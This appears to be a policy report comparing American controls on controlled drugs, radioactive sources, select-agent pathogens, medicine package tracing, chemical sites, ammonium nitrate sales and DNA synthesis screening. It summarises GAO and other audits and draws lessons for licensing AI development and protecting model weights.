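Most people who take controlled drugs are patients with prescriptions, and a system that flags unusual quantities will also flag patients who need them. Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) reports that opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 percent between January 2017 and August 2019. Some of the patients affected had taken high doses for years. Agnoli and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2021) studied about 114,000 patients on stable high doses, some of whom later had their doses reduced. After a reduction, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 for patients whose dose stayed the same. Doctors may have cut doses for patients already in difficulty, so the reductions may not have caused the whole difference.

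Distributors' limits can have similar effects. Since the 2022 settlement, pharmacists have complained that distributors cap their orders without telling them where the cap is. Secrecy makes the limits harder to evade, but it also prevents honest pharmacists from planning around them. The caps can also apply to buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction that is itself a controlled opioid. Shipments rose from 42 million doses in 2006 to 577 million in 2019 as health officials encouraged its use. A screening system that looks only for fast growth would treat that increase as a warning sign.

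People blame quotas for shortages, sometimes unfairly. When stimulants for attention deficit disorder ran short in 2022, many patients and politicians accused the DEA of setting the limits too low. The DEA and FDA replied that manufacturers had sold only about 70 percent of the amphetamine their quotas allowed that year. Still, a company that has used up its own quota can run short even if other companies have quota left. In 2026 the DEA proposed changing how companies apply for quotas, partly to help prevent shortages, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Updates Who Can Sign for Ordering Schedule I and II Drugs*.

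Restrictions on pseudoephedrine have also harmed people with colds, though less severely. After the drug went behind the counter, manufacturers replaced it in many products with phenylephrine, which shops can sell from open shelves. Many customers who wanted to avoid the logbook bought these products for more than fifteen years before the FDA's advisers concluded unanimously, in 2023, that phenylephrine does not relieve congestion when swallowed. In 2024 the agency proposed to remove it from the list of approved ingredients.

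## Registering and counting radioactive sources and dangerous pathogens

The DEA tracks billions of tablets through tens of thousands of pharmacies. Two other American programmes oversee far fewer items, each of which can do much more harm. The NRC and its state partners oversee about 80,000 of the larger radioactive sources, and only 230 universities, companies, government laboratories and other organisations are registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. With so few, regulators can know every holder by name. Counting differs between the two programmes because a radioactive source is a single object that stays in one place until somebody moves it, while a pathogen can multiply.

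### Licences and hazard categories

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, manufacturers to sterilise instruments, and inspection firms to find flaws in welds. A company that wants one applies to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or to its state government in the 41 states that have taken over this licensing. (Indiana became the 41st in September 2026, according to Newsroom America.) The company states which material it wants, how much, where it will keep it and what it will do with it. The licence restricts the company to those terms and also serves as an entry in a register.

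The other rules depend mostly on quantity. Regulators use a five-category scale from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which rates each radioactive source by dividing its quantity by the smallest amount of that material that could permanently injure a person. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) explains which controls apply in each category.

| Category | Multiple of the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury | Must the seller check the buyer's licence with a regulator or its database? | Does the national system track each source? |
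|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | No | No |
| 4 and 5 | Less than 1 | No | No |

Holders of category 1 and 2 quantities must also investigate the background of anyone with unescorted access, and monitor their storage areas continuously.

The National Source Tracking System, which opened in 2009, covers radioactive sources in the top two categories. Licence holders must report each time they make, ship, receive, dismantle or dispose of a source, by the close of the next business day. Each report gives the material, its strength, the manufacturer, the serial number and the address. Every January, licence holders check the sources they have on site against the database. The system can't track shipments in transit, but it is far quicker than the DEA's drug database, to which some companies report once a quarter.

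Before selling a category 1 or 2 quantity of radioactive material, the vendor has to confirm the buyer's licence, either by contacting the regulator or through the online License Verification System. NRC officials thought a fully automatic check impractical, because a licence caps the total a company may hold and a program would have to work out how much more the buyer could acquire. For category 3 the vendor has easier options, including getting a copy of the licence or the buyer's written assurance that it has one.

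### Three undercover tests

GAO has tested these controls three times with sham companies. *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* (Woodward, 2017) describes the first test, from 2007, in which investigators set up two fake businesses. The NRC issued the investigators a genuine licence for a category 4 quantity without visiting the company. They altered the licence, and suppliers then agreed to sell them a dangerous quantity. In a state that did its own licensing, officials said they would visit first, and the investigators withdrew their application. The NRC briefly stopped issuing licences, then told its staff to meet or visit applicants they had doubts about.

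Investigators tried again in 2015, using three companies to apply for category 3 licences, and the results were published in a 2016 report. Regulators refused two of the applications. According to Exchange Monitor, the third succeeded because the official accepted the company's assurances without examining key aspects of the business. The investigators had not tried to make the site look like a working firm. They altered this licence too, and vendors committed to sell them several category 3 quantities that together would have reached category 2. The NRC responded with letters to the states, extra training and two working groups, and in 2019 it issued new guidance on visits to unknown applicants.

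Stricter visits make a real licence harder to get, but they don't stop a buyer from forging one. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged a licence and sent copies to two American vendors, which each shipped a category 3 quantity. An investigator refused each delivery on arrival, and the material was returned. A foreign vendor caught the forgery by asking the state regulator whether the licence was real. No American rule required that check, and the vendor lost a sale by making it. Vendors must verify licences for category 1 and 2 quantities, so the investigators did not try to buy those, and the stronger checks remain untested.

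NRC officials agreed that vendors should verify category 3 licences. They said they could order this immediately if the danger justified it, but they did not think it did, so staff drafted an ordinary rule instead. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on whether to propose the rule, and NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) ended the effort the following month. In 2009, another two-to-two split had stopped a rule that would have added category 3 sources to the tracking system.

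The disagreement is mostly about which harms to count. A dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, would probably kill few people through radiation, whatever the category of the source, but it could make part of a city unusable for years. The NRC bases its security rules on prompt deaths and injuries from radiation, while the agencies responsible for nuclear security and homeland security also count evacuation, clean-up and lost business. In 2019 a contractor in Seattle accidentally breached a source and released a category 4 amount of caesium. The building stayed closed until April 2021, and the accident cost a total of $156 million.

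NRC staff estimated in 2017 that the most expensive version of category 3 tracking would cost about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, in 2023 dollars, or $28 million over ten years. Sandia National Laboratories has estimated the damage from one dirty bomb, using a category 1 or category 3 quantity, at $24 billion to $30 billion. On those figures, tracking would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an attack over the decade by about 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, and a better sales register would not deter someone who steals a source from its owner. But the NRC's refusal to require a phone call before each sale is hard to defend, because calls cost so little and the forged licences worked so easily.

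### Buying just below a limit

The 2022 investigators also bought a category 3 quantity from each of two vendors, showing that somebody might accumulate a category 2 quantity without ever facing the category 2 checks. Any threshold can be evaded this way when each seller sees only its own sales, even if every seller applies it correctly. People buying cold medicine to make methamphetamine had already found this gap.

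Honest companies also have a reason to stay below the category 2 limit, since crossing it brings background checks, monitored storage and paperwork. HSToday describes GAO's concern that the rules let licence holders keep several category 3 quantities, each just under that limit, at the same facility. The NRC replied that it was clarifying its guidance on when holders must add quantities together.

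If regulators lower the limit, buyers can still stay under it by splitting their orders into smaller purchases. They would need more purchases, which makes evasion harder, but more hospitals and small firms would have to comply. A better remedy is to add up each buyer's purchases, which requires someone to record small sales as well as large ones. Tracking category 3 sources would therefore also make the category 2 limit harder to evade, a benefit that is easy to miss when judging category 3 sources one at a time.

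### Theft by employees

Licence checks and sales records do little to stop people who already have access to radioactive sources. In April 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, intended to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. Homeland security officials consider trusted insiders the most likely people to attempt a dirty bomb attack, so much of the protection depends on security inside the licence holder's building.

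The NRC wants to relax some of those internal controls, following a May 2025 executive order to revise all its regulations. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would end weekly checks that category 2 material is still there, background reinvestigations every ten years, and the separate requirement to maintain and test alarms. It would require security refresher training every three years instead of every year. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

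Some of the proposal is reasonable. The NRC reports that no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a licence holder to withdraw anyone's access. It introduced the weekly check to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed, and now argues that staff who use a radiography device every day would notice if it were missing anyway. That argument is convincing for devices used daily but less so for sources in storage. Stored sources would still need alarms and monitoring, but the proposal removes the duty to test them.

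### The Select Agent Program

American controls on pathogens also began after a buyer lied about who he was. In 1995 an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection after falsely claiming to own a laboratory. Congress responded with rules on transfers of dangerous pathogens, but these did not cover laboratories that held them without sending or receiving any. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and use.

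The resulting Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, is based on a list that had nearly 70 entries at the end of 2024. They included the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and foot-and-mouth disease, and toxins such as ricin. "Tier 1" agents are those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. The agencies revised the list in January 2025.

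To work with anything on the list, an organisation must tell the regulator which agents it will use, name everyone who will have access, identify the rooms, and describe the work. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must usually renew every three years. If the work changes, the organisation must amend its registration. In 2024 the programme approved 551 changes to existing work objectives or their attachments. Because the regulator reviews each laboratory's own plans, registration restricts use much more tightly than a pesticide label does.

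The FBI checks each person's records every three years against a set of legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. The check covers only those bars, so a dangerous person with a clean record will pass. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whose job involved working with anthrax. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must now also assess whether staff are suitable, both before granting them access and afterwards.

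Every transfer needs advance approval, and the recipient must be registered. Even registered laboratories need separate approval for "restricted experiments", such as making a listed agent resistant to drugs in ways that could hinder treatment, or combining certain features of the two SARS viruses. The programme received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them.

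The latest full figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at year end | 230 |
| People approved for access at year end | 8,902 |
| People refused after an FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Transfers completed | 188 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
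| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |

That averages almost one inspection a year for each registered organisation, though some had several and others none. The programme issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

The term "release" covers any possible exposure of a worker, such as a needle-stick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the 273 releases caused illness. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them. A hospital laboratory, for instance, may handle a patient's sample on an open bench and only later discover that it contains a listed bacterium. The laboratory then has to register, destroy the sample or transfer it to someone who is registered. A supply-chain programme can't track listed pathogens only from the factory, because they also occur in patients, cattle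 and ticks.

### Anthrax that should have been dead

In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to contain only dead spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an army laboratory in Utah, which supplied killed anthrax to people developing detectors. Dugway treated the spores with radiation and then tried to grow a small portion to confirm that they were dead. The Defense Department found that the treatment had often failed and that the test had not detected the failures. Investigators retested 33 of the laboratory's batches and found live spores in 17. Dugway had been sending out such material for more than a decade, and nearly 200 laboratories, in every state and nine other countries, had received some directly or second-hand. Nobody fell ill, although some workers took antibiotics as a precaution.

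Dugway was registered, but the failure came from an exemption for dead anthrax, which is not a select agent. Once a batch had tested as dead, Dugway could ship it without approval and the recipients did not have to register. All the later controls therefore depended on one unreliable laboratory test. A 2016 GAO review found at least 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. In 2017 the agencies tightened the rules, requiring laboratories to validate their methods and send a signed certificate with killed material. Any programme that exempts a harmless version of a dangerous item needs a reliable way to show that it is harmless.

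### Counting things that copy themselves

An inventory of radioactive sources can reveal a theft because the thief leaves a gap. Each source has a serial number, and its strength falls at a known rate. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity about every 5.3 years, so a source that started at 100 units should measure

100 × 2^(−5/5.3) ≈ 52

after five years. If the source is missing, or someone has replaced it with a weaker one, an inspector with the database and a radiation meter can tell.

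An inventory of pathogens can still be correct after a theft, because someone can take a trace from a vial, grow it elsewhere and leave the vial in the freezer. Laboratories record how many vials they hold, but they can't record how many bacteria there should be, because the number changes whenever someone grows a culture. Toxins don't multiply, so the programme requires laboratories to record how much they currently have, and it exempts small amounts from registration. It doesn't exempt any amount of a listed bacterium or virus on grounds of quantity.

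Of the nine losses reported in 2024, eight were record-keeping problems, such as vials that staff had used or destroyed without updating the inventory, and the laboratory later recovered the ninth. Although these reports show that laboratories check their freezers, they provide almost no evidence about secret copying, which could happen without anyone reporting a loss. An inventory can also omit things that nobody remembers. In 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

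Counting is a weak safeguard, so the programme relies on controlling who can enter the room and what they may do there. Model weights call for the same approach because a thief can copy them just as quietly. Weights are harder to protect than pathogens in that copies are exact and can be sent across the world electronically, but easier in that they cannot be collected from nature, as a pathogen can from an infected animal. Someone might still build a comparable model independently, much as someone might order a pathogen's DNA instead of stealing a vial, a risk that sellers of synthetic DNA address by screening orders.

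### Lessons for AI

In *Catching bugs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) judge that the Select Agent Program has done good overall, and call it a precedent for licensing AI during development, before deployment. Handling a pathogen is risky whether or not a vaccine or weapon results, so a licence that applied only to finished products would come too late. Some dangers from AI could likewise arise during training. The programme also exempts low-risk biology, which is relevant to AI because most AI projects pose little danger.

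Anderson-Samways and Acharya offer limited evidence that licensing works. By 2016, when roughly 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, and by late 2021 it had prevented about ten hazardous experiments. These figures show that inspectors found serious problems and acted on them, but not how many accidents this avoided. The three experts interviewed were all former CDC officials who had worked with the programme as inspectors, and could be expected to think well of it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also acknowledge that AI experts already favoured some of the ideas they present as lessons, and that the programme only offers a model for these.

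A bigger difficulty is deciding who needs the licence. A laboratory knows when it is about to work with anthrax, because the pathogen is listed and its container is labelled. An AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. A development licence would therefore have to depend on something measurable in advance, such as the amount of computing power, and such limits go out of date, as the supercomputer controls did. The precedent shows that American law can require permission for research itself, but it is less helpful for identifying which research should need permission.

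Licensing may also discourage useful work. The number of registered organisations has fallen from around 300 in 2016 to 230, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024. Having fewer laboratories that hold anthrax may be what the public wants, or it may mean less research on treatments. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found only limited and mixed evidence that the rules had held back biodefence.

They are also fairly optimistic about government inspectors. The programme employs trained microbiologists and does not appear to outsource inspections, though they think outside advice would help inspectors keep up with new research. They doubt that governments could hire AI specialists as easily. Pay is only part of the problem, because AI has no handbook with a track record comparable to the one biosafety inspectors can use for containing known organisms.

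Their main criticism is that the fixed list covers only pathogens known to be dangerous, while the worst biological catastrophe might come from an engineered one. A checklist is clear, needs less expertise to apply and suits hazards that people already understand, but they prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list and also requires a licence for potentially dangerous research on new, engineered pathogens. Applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them. When they wrote, American policies on such research applied only to organisations with federal funding. A May 2025 executive order called for a strategy to cover the rest.

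The criticism is right, though slightly too strong. The American list can include pathogens that few people or none have made, such as hybrids of the two SARS viruses, and the rules on restricted experiments cover what a scientist plans to create. But someone still has to think of each danger before adding it. The list also doesn't rank pathogens by harm. The ordinary virus that causes Covid-19 has killed millions of people but isn't listed, because restricting a virus already widespread in hospitals would have achieved very little.

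Canada's approach also has a weakness, because applicants assess their own projects. Anderson-Samways and Acharya concede that even informed experts disagree about the danger of a pathogen that doesn't yet exist, and expect the same difficulty with AI. They suggest combining fixed tests for known hazards with a broader assessment of each system, and slowing or pausing development where nobody can assess the risk reliably. The combination makes sense, but the fixed tests would need to be replaced regularly. A developer who knows the test in advance can train a model to pass it, much as a laboratory that knows the inspector's checklist can tidy up the listed items. Unannounced visits help prevent this in laboratories, and the closest equivalent for AI would be tests that the developer has not seen.

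## Product tracing and customer screening by private sellers

Regulators can't monitor every pharmacy, farm supplier and buyer of synthetic DNA as closely as they monitor laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The companies that make and sell medicines, chemicals and synthetic DNA therefore do most of the monitoring themselves. The results are uneven. Package tracing for medicines is four years late at small pharmacies, Congress let the chemical security programme expire, the rules on fertiliser sales never took effect, and DNA sellers have screened orders mostly by choice.

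### A serial number on every package

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) in 2013 to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated medicines out of pharmacies. Unlike the DEA's database, the tracing system it requires tracks individual packages and covers most prescription medicines.

When a factory bottles blood-pressure tablets, it prints a square barcode on each label. Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers* says the barcode contains a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. When the factory sells the bottle to a wholesaler, it sends an electronic file with the serial numbers in the shipment and a statement that the sale is lawful. The wholesaler does the same when it sells the bottle to a pharmacy. Tracing ends at the pharmacy because the law doesn't require it to record which patient received which bottle.

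If the number on the bottle doesn't match the file, the cause is often clerical, such as a worker packing the wrong case. The pharmacist must set a suspect bottle aside and investigate, which includes asking the manufacturer whether it issued that number. The manufacturer has 24 hours to answer. If the pharmacy concludes that the bottle is illegitimate, it must keep the bottle away from patients and, within 24 hours of that conclusion, tell the FDA and the companies it trades with.

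A matching serial number doesn't prove that a product is genuine. In December 2023 the FDA said it had seized thousands of units of counterfeit Ozempic, the diabetes drug, and told pharmacies to look for one lot number and one serial number. Thousands of packages with the same serial number are obviously fakes, but a pharmacist holding only one of them can't see the others. If the forger copied the number from a real package, the manufacturer may confirm it as genuine. Checking the serial number also can't show whether someone has replaced the contents of a real package. Gilead, which makes HIV drugs, reported in January 2022 that counterfeiters had put other tablets into authentic Gilead bottles.

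The government also has no central file of these sales. Each company keeps its own purchase and sales records, and the FDA has to ask the companies one after another to trace a bottle back to the factory. This protects commercial secrets and works well enough for investigating a known fake, but it is much less useful for noticing a pattern that nobody has reported. The DEA could at least have noticed such patterns in its opioid data.

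### Ten years' notice and four more of delay

The law gave companies ten years to prepare for electronic tracing of packages, which was due in November 2023. The FDA postponed enforcement after hearing from pharmacy organisations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. When the postponement was about to end, the agency issued exemptions. Its *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond Stabilization Period* gives staggered dates for larger companies, and its *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024) gave small pharmacies until November 2026. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* now gives small pharmacies another year.

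| Type of company | Original deadline | End of exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | November 2023 | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | November 2023 | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies and other dispensers with 26 or more full-time employees | November 2023 | 27 November 2025 |
| Dispensers with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians | November 2023 | 27 November 2027 |

There was a good reason for the delays. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Exemptions from November 27, 2024 Compliance Deadline* reports that companies doubted they could comply without slowing deliveries. A hypothetical wholesaler that ships a million packages a day and has errors in 1 percent of its data would have to hold back 10,000 packages daily, nearly all of them genuine, and patients would notice the delayed deliveries sooner than they would notice a counterfeit.

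Small pharmacies have the hardest time with drug tracing. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) mentions their limited money and lack of systems that can exchange data with suppliers. An independent owner can't spread the cost of software over thousands of shops, as a chain can. According to Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, by November 2027 small pharmacies must be able to exchange transaction data electronically, verify suspect products, answer other companies' verification requests and trace individual packages.

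The exemption lifts only specified requirements, as ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains. In *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), NCPA, the association for independent pharmacies, reminds members that they must still buy only from authorised companies, investigate suspect products and keep access to their transaction records. Still, counterfeiters would find it easier to sell to pharmacies that can't yet check packages electronically.

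The FDA wants the extra year to survey small pharmacies, publish the results and hold a public meeting. NCPA counted just over 500 responses from a sector of roughly 19,000 independent pharmacies. Those that answered may be better organised or more annoyed than the rest, so the survey may not show whether 2027 is realistic.

### Ranking chemical sites

For industrial chemicals, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead sought to secure the places that hold them. In 2007 it set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran. Under the programme, as described in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), DHS listed 322 chemicals that terrorists might release, steal or sabotage, and set a threshold quantity for each. Any site at or above a threshold, unless exempt, had to complete an online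 survey called a Top-Screen, stating what it held, how much and how it stored it.

DHS then calculated a risk score for each site from the likely consequences of an attack, the site's vulnerability and the threat. It placed high-risk sites in four tiers and required nothing further of the rest. By February 2018 it had assessed 29,195 sites with its revised method and designated 3,500, or 12 percent, as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, including ones for fences, access and cybersecurity. Inspectors checked whether the sites carried out their plans.

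Each site could choose how to meet the standards. From 2015, sites in the two lower tiers could instead adopt a list of specific measures and get faster approval. GAO had found by 2017 that few did. This is weak evidence that companies don't always prefer a clear rule, since a standard list may not suit the buildings of a warehouse or a university laboratory.

The ranking depended on accurate survey answers. Sites holding toxic chemicals originally had to calculate how far a dangerous cloud would spread themselves. In 2015 GAO redid the calculation for a random sample and estimated that about 4,200 sites had got it wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2,800 to 5,800. DHS responded by asking sites for the underlying facts and doing the calculation itself. Its staff also began checking surveys by hand, and rejected 1,956 between October 2016 and February 2018.

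Sites that never filled in the survey were a worse problem. In April 2013 about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded during a fire at a depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The owner had reported its stock to a Texas agency but not to DHS. According to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014), 1,345 sites had reported ammonium nitrate to DHS by that August, but the true number was unknown, partly because farms were exempt and other sites may have failed to report. State and federal lists for Texas and Alabama also didn't match.

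### What the programme achieved

DHS's most persuasive figures concern sites that left the programme. In testimony to Congress, Spaulding (2012) said that more than 1,800 sites had got rid of their listed chemicals entirely and more than 900 others had cut their stocks enough to stop being high-risk. A company that can switch to a safer chemical or order smaller deliveries has a good reason to do so if it avoids an inspection. Removing a chemical from a site prevents its theft from there, though some of these changes would have happened anyway and some may just have moved the chemicals to another site.

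In August 2023, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by 60 percent, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief*. An article by CISA in HSToday gives nearly the same average and mentions tens of thousands of new cameras, alarms, fences and locks. But GAO had found in 2018 that DHS's planned measure compared a site's first security plan with its approved one, and did not capture how much vulnerability fell once the site carried out the plan. If the 60 percent figure comes from such a comparison, it reflects improvements in sites' plans more than reductions in their vulnerability.

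Murray (2023), then CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. Operators of those sites knew an inspector was coming, so sites without inspections probably have more gaps.

CISA also vetted people with access to dangerous chemicals by checking their names against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies can't do this themselves because they can't see the list. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, includes a letter in which DHS reports that it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on this for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. A listing doesn't prove that someone planned an attack, but the cost seems low for finding a danger that no employer could have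 found alone.

### The lapse

Congress had extended CFATS's expiry date four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill, and the programme's authority expired on 28 July. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records Paul's objections that the programme burdened businesses, kept new businesses out and duplicated other agencies' work.

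Paul had some support for the last point. In 2021 GAO found that CFATS requirements overlapped with those of six of the eight other federal programmes it examined. It also found that some sites exempt from CFATS might not be properly covered by any programme. These findings are a good argument for merging programmes, but ending CFATS made the gaps larger.

Every duty under CFATS stopped at once, so sites no longer had to report their chemicals, follow their security plans or admit inspectors. They also lost access to watchlist checks. Four months later, Murray estimated that at least 200 new sites had acquired dangerous quantities of listed chemicals and that about 36,000 people had gained access without vetting. If those people matched the watchlist at the programme's overall rate, about one of them would have been on it.

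CISA still offers advice and training through a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but with fewer staff. GAO found that CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later, and that CISA had cut most on-site assessments. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have staff vetted voluntarily. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, although CISA's own officials had described the lack of vetting as a significant risk. By June 2026 CISA had not assessed how the lapse had affected security, and its old data were no longer in a form that GAO could readily review. Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that a few years without one would be weak evidence about the lapse's effect.

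### A fertiliser law without rules

Even at full strength, CFATS covered security at sites but not the sale or transfer of chemicals, as Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008) pointed out. In December 2007, Congress tried to fill this gap for one chemical, ammonium nitrate, by including a law on its sale in a large spending bill. Ammonium nitrate is used as a fertiliser and in mining explosives, and Timothy McVeigh used it in the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Some security specialists already thought the law too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fertilizer law seen as weak on security* (2007).

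Domestic Preparedness reported that DHS had six months to develop the registration system and start using it. The department published a proposed rule in August 2011. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* says the rule would require buyers and sellers to register, pass a check against the terrorist watchlist and obtain a number. A seller would have to refuse anyone who lacked a valid number and photo identification, unless a registered buyer had authorised that person to collect the order. Sellers would also have to report thefts and keep records of each sale for two years.

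The design is simple and covers every seller, but DHS never completed the rule. It commissioned further studies, the last published in 2019. In September 2025, the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still listed the programme under "Long-Term Actions". The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that agencies use this category for items on which they expect no action soon. Because of the delay, some states wrote their own rules, but Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015) reported experts' concern that a buyer could drive to a state without any.

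The United States has had a law on ammonium nitrate sales for nearly nineteen years, but no seller has to follow it because DHS has not finished the rule to implement it. The case for leaving the rule unfinished is that registration would burden many farmers to stop very few people, and that other chemicals can also be used to make explosives, which is why a 2017 National Academies study looked at a whole group of them. But if DHS had concluded that the law was a bad idea, it could have asked Congress to repeal it.

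### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a different task, because the product is new each time. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Most customers are researchers making medicines, enzymes or diagnostic tests, but a few sequences could help someone recreate a dangerous virus or toxin without stealing a sample.

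A careful DNA synthesis provider screens both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a biologist has to review the matches and decide which are worrying. The provider also checks that the customer exists, works at a real institution and has a plausible reason for the order, because a sequence that is routine for a vaccine laboratory may be alarming when ordered to a private address. It may also contact the institution's biosafety officer. If doubts remain, the provider refuses the order and can alert the FBI.

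Gene synthesis providers began screening voluntarily. In 2009, several large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US government published guidance in 2010. The consortium has said its members represent about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, but a customer who wants to avoid screening needs to find only one provider outside it.

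In April 2024, the White House tried to extend screening without a new law. Its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening required federal agencies to make screening a condition of research funding, so that grant holders could buy only from providers that declared they followed the framework. It also covered makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory synthesize its own DNA. The funding condition was a clever use of purchasing power, because many of the industry's customers depend on federal grants. But it put the duty on buyers who were already among the least suspicious. Privately funded buyers could use other providers, and providers that didn't want federal business could ignore the framework.

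In May 2025 an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and make screening "verifiable". This was reasonable because the framework relied on providers' own declarations. The deadline passed in August without a replacement, leaving laboratories and providers unsure what they would have to do. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed screening requirements as part of a Biotech Act. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require sellers to carry out screening.

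Published tests suggest that declarations aren't enough. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered genetic material related to a dangerous pathogen from 38 providers, in ways that thorough screening should have caught. Thirty-six of them filled the orders. The providers broke no law, since none required them to screen, and the material was harmless. One test can't show how often providers miss real threats, but a failure rate of 95 percent is cause for concern.

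AI design tools make screening harder, because screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known sequences, and a protein-design model can propose an unfamiliar sequence that might work in the same way. Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led group, reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening tools missed many such redesigned proteins in a computer-based test. Before publishing, they worked with the tools' makers on an update, after which the tools caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work. The group didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. The update shows that screening can keep up with design tools for a while, provided that every seller installs it.

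### What keeps private monitoring going

A seller that screens carefully pays for the work and turns away some customers, who may then buy from a less careful competitor. The foreign vendor that caught GAO's forged radioactive-materials licence, for example, lost a sale. A legal duty on all sellers removes most of this disadvantage, at least within one country. Such a duty may also encourage voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service notes that offshore oil and gas companies, which federal security law regulates, voluntarily share more information with the government than some less regulated parts of the industry. Large offshore companies might do so anyway, but regulation gives companies and agencies a reason to get to know each other.

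Sellers also need to compare information with each other, because a buyer refused by one can try another. Medicine companies have a common format for their data, although it is still not cheap for a village pharmacy to use. DNA providers have no established way to warn each other about a customer, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed creating one.

Companies will share little information if they expect to be penalized for it. Chemical companies told GAO that close relationships with CISA's specialists had let them discuss weaknesses frankly without fearing a penalty. Those relationships ended when the specialists left, which is a good reason to put such protection in law. Congress has temporarily protected companies that share information about cyberattacks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*,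 reports that a stopgap keeps the protection in place until 11 December 2026, and that banks and utilities want it extended to 2035. Protection should cover only the act of reporting. A drug distributor that reports a suspicious order, for example, should still be liable if it ships the order.

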